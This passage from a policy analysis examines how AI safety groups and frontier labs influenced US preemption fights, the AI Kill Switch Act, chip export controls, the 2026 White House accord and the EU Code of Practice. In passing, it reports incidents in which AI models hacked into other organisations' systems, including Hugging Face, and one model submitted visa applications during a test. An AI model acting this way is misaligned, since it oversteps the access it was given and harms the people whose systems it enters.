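| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Federal rules as a minimum | No text yet |

Supporters of preemption have had to offer more safety regulation, or ask less of the states, at almost every step. Safety groups couldn't have produced that trend alone, but after each defeat the industry had to concede more in the next proposal. By helping to block preemption, these groups therefore also affected what a future federal law might contain.

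### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down," according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Developers would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. It could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, and ten times as much for ignoring an emergency order.

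The bill covers a system only if training it used more than $100 million of computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Depending on how regulators define a system, the revenue test could exempt a new model for its first year on sale. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems a company does not offer to others, so it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. California's law has a similar gap.

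Carson and Steinhauser both praised the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The article quotes OpenAI on the breach and Anthropic on a separate dispute over export controls, but quotes neither company on the bill. There is no public record of any group helping to write it. The best evidence of outside influence is the bill's resemblance to SB 1047, which also required a full shutdown capability and applied above $100 million in training costs. Lieu could have arrived at both provisions independently, since a shutdown switch is an obvious idea after a model escapes, but the nonprofits had put a shutdown requirement into legislative language two years earlier.

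The bill is still in the Homeland Security Committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Lieu wants to pass it before then. If that fails, he will be able to reintroduce it more easily than most sponsors could, because on November 18 House Democrats, who will hold the majority, elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. Lieu accepts preemption in principle but would reject a federal ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Moran, whom Leading the Future supported in the election, is helping start a House caucus on AI safety.

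### Chip exports

Outsiders have come closest to getting new rules in the area of export controls. Advanced AI depends on chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, that few companies can make. Even fewer companies supply the machines used to manufacture them. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown institute that Open Philanthropy funded, argued for restricting China's access to the machines. The Biden administration restricted both chips and machines in October 2022, when former staff of the center held White House posts. In 2024 researchers at two other think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published ways to verify a chip's location.

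Nvidia fought later export controls and often won. In April 2025 Anthropic supported a Biden rule that capped chip exports by country, and asked the Trump administration to tighten it. Nvidia ridiculed Anthropic's warnings about smuggling, and the administration withdrew the rule about two weeks later. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed. Both times a frontier lab lost to a chipmaker, which suggests that economic importance counts for more than building the most capable models.

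Nvidia also won in Congress that year. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China. With White House support, Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove it from the defense bill. Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Nvidia's entire federal lobbying budget for 2025 was roughly $5 million, so Banks surely overstated what the company spent on this one measure.

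This year's defense bill may reverse the result. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that three bipartisan export bills were set for inclusion in the Senate version. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) credits Banks with getting the first of them in. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

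- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in other countries and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad, much as the think tanks had proposed.
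- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan. Negotiators softened it so that companies could still service some machines in China with American permission.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that this was the last approval the measures needed to be added to the defense bill. They are not yet law, but they have a good chance of passing because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

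If the chip-control bills pass, think tanks will have supplied some of the ideas, but most of the votes will have come from members concerned about China. Spying allegations involving Huang, which he disputes, also made tighter laws more likely, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Chip controls are also unusually easy for a safety group to win, because they mainly hurt a chipmaker and its foreign customers. The same coalition would not support limits on what American labs may build.

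### Blocking and passing

People outside the AI labs don't seem to have trouble getting invited to testify. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, for example, the witnesses were one lab executive, Amodei, and two academics, Bengio and Russell. Tran and colleagues noted that industry has a large advantage in congressional testimony, but nobody seems to have published a full count of witnesses at hearings on frontier AI.

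So far, AI safety organizations without frontier models have had most of their success in Congress by blocking legislation. They and their allies have stopped every attempt to preempt state AI laws by statute, even though the companies opposing them had far more lobbyists. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had frontier models, and none of them could get the preemption that the industry wanted. This counts against the strong claim that labs reliably get their way because they build the models.

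The safety groups were defending the status quo on preemption, and blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. They have won nothing on a binding federal safety law, where they are the ones seeking change. Companies that prefer no federal rules have benefited, but lobbying may not be the cause, since the labs that say they want a national law haven't got one either. Proposals that go further have even less support. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Congress is nowhere near doing either.

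The weight claim therefore remains largely untested on new federal rules, because Congress has not yet had to choose between a strong safety bill and the labs' objections to it. It may have to make that choice in 2027. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Amodei plans to campaign for strong guardrails, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws.

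## Who is in the room when the White House makes AI policy?

While Congress argued over a safety bill, the White House made its own agreement with technology companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies to start using it the same day.

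An agreement like this needs no hearing, public comment period or vote. The White House could invite anyone it liked, so the guest list is the most direct test of the claim about access.

### What the companies promised

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of safety controls in detail. The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed to some on December 3 at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

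| Commitment | What is due |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) and keep it from hacking other systems | A roadmap by December 31, 2026, and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Team in place by December 31 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Auditor hired by December 31, with no date for finishing the work |
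| An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this | Companies aim to hold a meeting by January 31 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no penalties.

### The guest list

The White House AI lunch had 31 guests, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, described it as a gathering of "the world's most powerful officials and executives." Tang (2026), in a Chinese account of the seating plan, names more than a dozen guests, all from companies or the government. There is no sign that anyone from a safety nonprofit or a university attended.

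Outsiders also had little chance to comment on the text. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner. Zuckerberg discussed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft around before the lunch. Huang helped gather support, and he and administration officials helped shape the wording. Everyone Stan names as having worked on the text was an executive or an official. The accord was signed about a week after the dinner, which left no time for a public consultation.

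This is the best evidence so far in American policy for the access claim, that officials leave people out because they don't build AI. But the guest list doesn't quite fit that explanation. It included the heads of several companies that aren't frontier labs: Broadcom and Micron, which make chips; ServiceNow, which sells business software; and Palo Alto Networks, which sells computer security. The guests from outside government all had senior jobs at important technology companies, whether or not those companies trained frontier models.

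Building frontier models got Anthropic into the room, although Tang places Dario Amodei near the far end of the table, while Musk and Huang sat on either side of Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing frontier development, but nothing in the accord would slow it. Amodei signed and told reporters it was only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Meta, which has never based its case for building AI on safety, wrote the draft. A safety-minded lab can therefore be in the room and still have to choose between signing a rival's text and refusing to sign.

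Refusing was possible. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon both attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

### Borrowed ideas or only similar ones?

Organizations that don't build frontier models had proposed much of what is in the accord. SB 1047, the report of California's working group, and the September letter from 20 organizations to Senate leaders had all called for outside audits or assessments. Governor Newsom had ordered plans for independent verification 11 days before the lunch.

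The layered structure also has a precedent in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, a 2022 paper by Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. Schuett suggested that AI companies adopt a model common in banking, in which managers run the controls, a second team oversees how they manage the risks, and internal auditors report to the board on whether the whole system works.

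No published draft, letter or official's account links the accord to any of the proposals it resembles, and Zuckerberg could have drafted it without having read anything by a safety group. The commitment to internal controls has a closer source in the labs' own safety frameworks, and the rest looks like ordinary corporate governance. Companies listed on American stock exchanges already check their accounts with internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Meta's 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission similarly required an independent privacy committee on its board and regular reviews by an outside assessor.

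The accord's timing is easier to explain. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Mascellino connects the accord's language on hacking to those disclosures, and Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of safety failures yet. This supports the view that evidence of danger, which the labs produced mostly by accident, influences officials more than anyone's standing does.

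The safety groups may still have had an indirect influence, because years of bills and papers on outside audits made audits an obvious thing for a company to offer. That would be agenda-setting, a real form of influence but nearly impossible to prove here. Even so, the groups got much less than they had asked for, because they wanted the law to require audits. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, then promised in the accord to hire auditors voluntarily. The incidents may have changed their minds. But a promise that nobody can enforce also commits them to much less than a law would, and it can weaken the case for passing one. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them.

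### Who may be an auditor

The audits could bring outsiders into the process. Mascellino's summary of the accord mentions no qualification for an auditor or evaluator except being independent and external, so either could be an accounting firm, a security company or a nonprofit such as METR.

An auditor would see things that no lobbyist sees, but the lab would have to invite it. If a company can choose its auditor, pay it and decide whether to rehire it, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The law deals with the same problem in finance by licensing auditors, inspecting their work and making them liable for bad audits, but the accord has no equivalent.

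### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the task force that now oversees the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are among the largest donors to Leading the Future. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

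The force began by rebuking Anthropic, one of whose models had submitted visa applications during a test. It told AI companies to report and immediately fix any such behavior. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a system for labs to report hacks and other problems. No new law backs these demands, and the force did not discuss one at its first official meeting, on October 15.

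At that meeting, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It announced that it would engage with frontier developers throughout (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on AI risk, including cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability." The council draws its members from outside the government, so the report is the most likely place for independent experts to have a say, but that depends on whom the council consults.

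### How the Biden White House did it

The Biden administration also began with the companies. In July 2023 seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, protect the weights from theft, and publish what the models could and couldn't do. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined in September. Like the accord, these commitments were voluntary and had no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon signed the commitments but not the accord.

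Biden also met people from outside the industry while his staff were working on the commitments. In June 2023 he discussed AI in San Francisco with a group that included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Tristan Harris, who runs the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology; and Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League studies bias in AI.

Outsiders seem to have had the most influence on the executive order that Biden signed that October. The order used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to require developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order and had advanced some of its provisions, including the reporting requirements. It cited an AI researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of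 an internal RAND meeting.

If that report is right, RAND, a nonprofit research institute, helped write the first binding federal requirement aimed at frontier labs. That would be among the strongest evidence against both the access claim and the weight claim. RAND had no frontier model, but it had expertise, a long relationship with the national security agencies, and a president, Jason Matheny, who had worked in the Biden White House until 2022. A newer safety group without those connections might not have had the same hearing. The requirement was also fairly mild, because the labs had to report what they were doing and had already promised in July to share information about risks with the government.

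The requirement lasted less than 15 months. According to PPC Land, Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this the previous summer, so the election is enough to explain the revocation, whatever the labs wanted. One part of the order survived in California's SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

In June 2026 Trump restored a weaker version of the idea with an order under which labs can give security agencies access to their most capable models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary and that the government can't use it to block a release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

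| Measure | Outsiders' known part | Force | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments, 2023 | Biden met academics and nonprofits during the same period | Voluntary | The next administration made its own agreements |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | RAND reportedly helped to draft it | Binding reporting requirements | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Trump's order on early access, June 2026 | None known | Voluntary | In effect |
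| White House accord, September 2026 | None known | Voluntary | First deadlines on December 31 |

The president changed between 2023 and 2026, but both administrations dealt with many of the same companies, and the safety groups still had no frontier models. An outsider's access to the White House therefore seems to depend more on whether the president's staff want independent advice than on whether the outsider builds AI. Labs have more secure access, since both presidents invited Anthropic, even though the second president's allies openly dislike it. That is an advantage of building frontier models, or at least of running a company too important to leave out.

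### The government's own testers

Government scientists could in principle give the White House technical advice that doesn't come from the labs. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department for this purpose in late 2023. Its first head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that doesn't build frontier models. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

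The center can examine any model on public sale, but it needs a lab's cooperation to test one before release or without its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide early access in August 2024. No law requires them to continue, so a lab that disliked the center's findings could refuse early access to its next model. Access is the one respect in which building models clearly matters for expertise, because even the government depends on the labs for it.

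CAISSI is also short of money and leadership. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now the acting director. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, so at least one lab doesn't seem to want a weak tester.

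In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

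Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that she hoped such jobs would go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, because being closer makes the center easier to consult and to overrule. Without published reports, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials are following the center's advice, and nonprofits and academics lose a source of evidence that doesn't come from the labs.

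The administration has not said how it will check whether the six companies keep their promises under the accord. CAISSI would be the obvious choice, but its annual budget is less than half what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

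## Who shaped the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI?

The European Union regulates frontier models through the AI Act, a binding law that applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts stricter duties on the most capable ones, which it treats as posing "systemic risk." The Act states those duties only in broad terms, so a second text, the Code of Practice, describes how companies can comply.

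### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, so software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk and a spam filter did not. A model like OpenAI's GPT-3 has no single intended use, so it largely fell outside the rules. A small company that built a recruitment tool on such a model would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, while the model's developer would have had almost no obligations.

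The Future of Life Institute objected to this gap in its August 2021 response to the Commission's consultation, and lobbied to close it. The member governments, which negotiate together as the Council, at first considered exempting general-purpose systems, in a November 2021 draft from Slovenia's presidency. In May 2022, France held the presidency and proposed duties for the systems' developers. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024).

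Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 report with the German group LobbyControl, credits ChatGPT with putting general-purpose AI models firmly on the political agenda. That is probably right about Parliament. But ChatGPT came out only six days before the Council adopted its position, and the governments had already been negotiating duties for developers for months. People without frontier models had therefore raised the issue before most voters had heard of it. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the institute, because academics made the same argument and a careful lawyer could have spotted the gap.

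The companies lobbied early too. In September 2022 OpenAI gave EU officials a white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. TIME, which published the paper in June 2023, reported that Google and Microsoft had also wanted the heaviest duties to fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose. Parliament's text did not class general-purpose models as high-risk, as OpenAI had wanted, but it added separate duties for the developers of what it called foundation models, including assessing and reducing risks. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat within days.

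### The compromise of December 2023

The most serious opposition to the rules came from two European start-ups. Mistral, founded in Paris in spring 2023, had France's former digital minister, Cédric O, as an adviser and shareholder. Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, had influence with the German government. Both wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of models, and warned that strict rules would leave the market to American companies. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first, and the negotiations nearly collapsed.

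Neither start-up had a model as capable as OpenAI's. They had influence because their governments hoped they would become national champions, a form of structural power that a nonprofit can't have. Being French or German helped them, as did building AI. The governments may have held the same views without the start-ups' influence, since both worried about falling behind in technology.

After about 36 hours of talks that December, the negotiators agreed on two tiers of rules. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's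 threshold.

Corporate Europe Observatory says the talks "severely watered down" most of the binding obligations, which is fair when compared with Parliament's text. But the safety side gained a great deal compared with the 2021 proposal, because developers went from almost no duties to duties backed by fines. France, Germany and Italy did not get the purely voluntary system they had asked for.

Industry did get vague rules, which moved the argument over details into the Code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) links the vagueness to how late general-purpose AI entered the legislative process, so lobbyists may not have caused it.

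### Thirteen outsiders write the Code

The Commission's new AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and draft the Code. Most were academics, and none represented a frontier lab. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures to reduce systemic risk. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of Parliament now at Stanford, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. Their vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Marta Ziosi, who later wrote the Carnegie report on California's law.

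Nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The chairs published three drafts, in November, December and March, and participants could comment on each in writing and at online meetings. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone, according to the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They published the final Code on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

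A professor who had never run a frontier lab drafted safety rules for OpenAI and Google, which is strong evidence against the access claim. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, objected to "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and pointed out that members of civil society were leading the working groups.

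Bengio may not have gotten the Code he wanted, because the experts had to stay within the Act and the Commission and the member governments had to approve the result. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a Future of Life Institute website, the experts who drafted the safety chapter cited difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but also called it "the best framework of its kind in the world."

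### Who could talk to the drafters

Companies that build models had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, criticized these workshops, drawing on leaked lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organizations could not attend.

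Everyone else met in large online sessions. Participants submitted questions in advance through the polling tool Slido and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants had no chat, could not unmute themselves, and could otherwise react only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

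The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same channels, according to Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The claim about equal channels is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's own *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which states that model providers had dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation" because the Code was mainly addressed to them. The AI Act article quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* also distinguishes between participants. It lets the AI Office invite model providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process."

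Only companies that had built a model could attend these workshops, whereas building one was not the condition of entry to the White House lunch. Hugging Face and the small Finnish company Silo AI were on the list too, so it did not have to be a frontier model. There is a reasonable case for consulting the companies that will have to carry out a rule. The Commission's secrecy is harder to defend. It had promised to give all participants the minutes of the workshops, and the two groups' sources said it never did.

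The two groups also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to organize the process and summarize written comments. One of the consultants, Wavestone, had just won a Microsoft partner award. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. Nobody has shown that the consultants' summaries biased the drafts, though summaries can do so.

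Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. The published participation figures conflict, so they don't resolve the dispute.

| Source | Who was counted | Industry | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPIC (2024), a picture agencies' association | 427 respondents to the consultation before drafting | 32% | 16%, plus 25% rightsholders and 13% academics |
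| CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* | Participants in the drafting | About 20% | No figure, but civil society and experts together "substantially outnumber" industry |
| European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) | Participants in the drafting | Nearly half | 11% |

CEPIC's figures describe a different group, so they don't conflict with the others. The last two sets conflict with each other, perhaps because they differ on whether publishers, small businesses that use AI and individual academics count as industry, civil society or neither. The European Partnership for Democracy complains of an ambiguous "other" category, which could include many people.

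Headcounts also matter less here than in a vote, because a thousand participants can't all persuade 13 drafters. One person at an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that big technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil society organizations combined. Many nonprofits had one or two people to follow the entire process.

### What changed between the drafts

CSIS, a Washington think tank, divides civil society into groups concerned with catastrophic risk, groups concerned with consumer and human rights, and rightsholders such as authors and publishers. The three had different goals and were not equally successful.

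The catastrophic-risk groups cared most about whether outsiders would test a model before its release. Companies called mandatory outside assessment burdensome and beyond the scope of the Act. The second draft largely followed the companies' position, committing them to use external assessors only in residual cases. Safety groups still wanted a firm requirement, and CSIS notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with them. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights group WITNESS, criticized the third draft for moving away from outside evaluation as the default. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that industry bodies still found that draft's external assessments burdensome.

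The final text is firmer and requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, with access to, for example, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the model is comparably safe to one already proven safe, or the company can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. A company could interpret either exception broadly to avoid testing. Torchio and Goodger (2025) still expect outside testing to become normal, since companies like to present each new model as different from the last. They make this prediction in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a think-tank brief in which they thank the institute for its help.

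Two months later, California's legislators dropped outside audits from SB 53 after businesses objected. The same labs faced a similar demand in both places, and outsiders did better where academics drafted the rules. The comparison is imperfect because signing the Code is voluntary, while SB 53 is law.

The rights groups had less success, at least until the end. The second draft had one list of risks that companies had to address, including nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and another of risks they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the first list to the second. The third draft moved it, probably at least partly because of their requests, although other companies may have wanted the same thing.

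The final Code dropped the optional list after protests. Companies must now also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Code still does not name discrimination among them, and Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to add it. The risks that worry AI safety groups most stayed on the mandatory list throughout. This may be due less to those groups' skill than to the low cost of complying, because the frontier labs were already testing for several of these risks under their own safety frameworks.

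| Draft | Change | Whom it favored |
|---|---|---|
| Second, December 2024 | Outside assessors before release only in residual cases | Industry |
| Second | Companies review their safety frameworks every six months instead of every year | Safety groups |
| Third, March 2025 | Discrimination becomes an optional risk | Google and Microsoft |
| Final, July 2025 | Outside evaluators required, with two exceptions | Safety groups |
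| Final | Optional list of risks removed | Rights groups, in part |
| Final | Adequacy assessments and separate whistleblower protections removed | Industry |

Sources disagree about whether the final text protects whistleblowers. Torchio and Goodger list this protection among the things removed, while artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* includes it among the things companies must ensure. Both are probably describing the same change. The final text no longer has a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers, but it includes a weaker form of that commitment within a general duty to maintain a healthy risk culture.

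Safety testing may have survived partly because companies focused more on fighting the copyright rules. The nonprofit source who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory had seen resistance to outside evaluation, but said it was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright." The third draft reduced several firm copyright duties to requirements to make reasonable efforts.

Companies also reportedly had privileged access to late drafts of the code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote in June that the Commission had given a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz is a former Commission official and Oueslati works for an AI governance nonprofit, so both knew the process well but were not neutral. In July, several members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had led its negotiations on the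 Act, objected to last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk. They also said most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted, according to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Benifei still thought Parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

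### The power to refuse

Outsiders were writing the Code, but companies kept a lot of influence over it, mostly because it needed their signatures. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without them it would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources," so the drafters had to concede enough to get companies to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had made signatures the measure of success, which let companies bargain by threatening not to sign.

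Nonprofits had no such threat to make. When Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process, the drafting continued. Other nonprofits stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them, though they knew their presence helped the Commission call the process inclusive.

This supports the claim about weight, but the companies' leverage came from being the ones who had to follow the rules. That leverage was limited, because a company that doesn't sign the Code still has to follow the Act and prove its compliance another way. The Commission could also have written the rules itself if the Code had failed.

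Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as warning that the Code's "over-reach will throttle" frontier AI in Europe. Meta had announced in February 2025, before the third draft came out, that it would not sign, so the final wording can hardly have been its only reason.

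Anthropic's signature made the Code of Practice somewhat easier to defend politically against Meta's objections. But OpenAI's and Google's signatures did the same, and neither company gives safety as its reason for building AI. This is therefore a weak argument for having one more frontier lab.

### Enforcement and the simplification package

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on sale before August 2025 have another year to comply, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

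The US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code in April 2025, and that July the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in the rules. The simplification package, a set of amendments meant to ease the burden on business, later postponed a large part of the AI Act, but the powers over general-purpose models still began on time. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028, according to Gao (2026), in the Chinese outlet Yicai.

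The duties that frontier labs had opposed since 2022 survived better than those on ordinary businesses. Safety groups probably deserve little credit for this. The Commission had tied the delay to technical standards for high-risk systems, which were late, whereas the Code was finished and most large developers had signed it.

It is less certain whether the AI Office can use its powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot fine anyone, had about 250 employees in 2025. On August 24, the office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers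 and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

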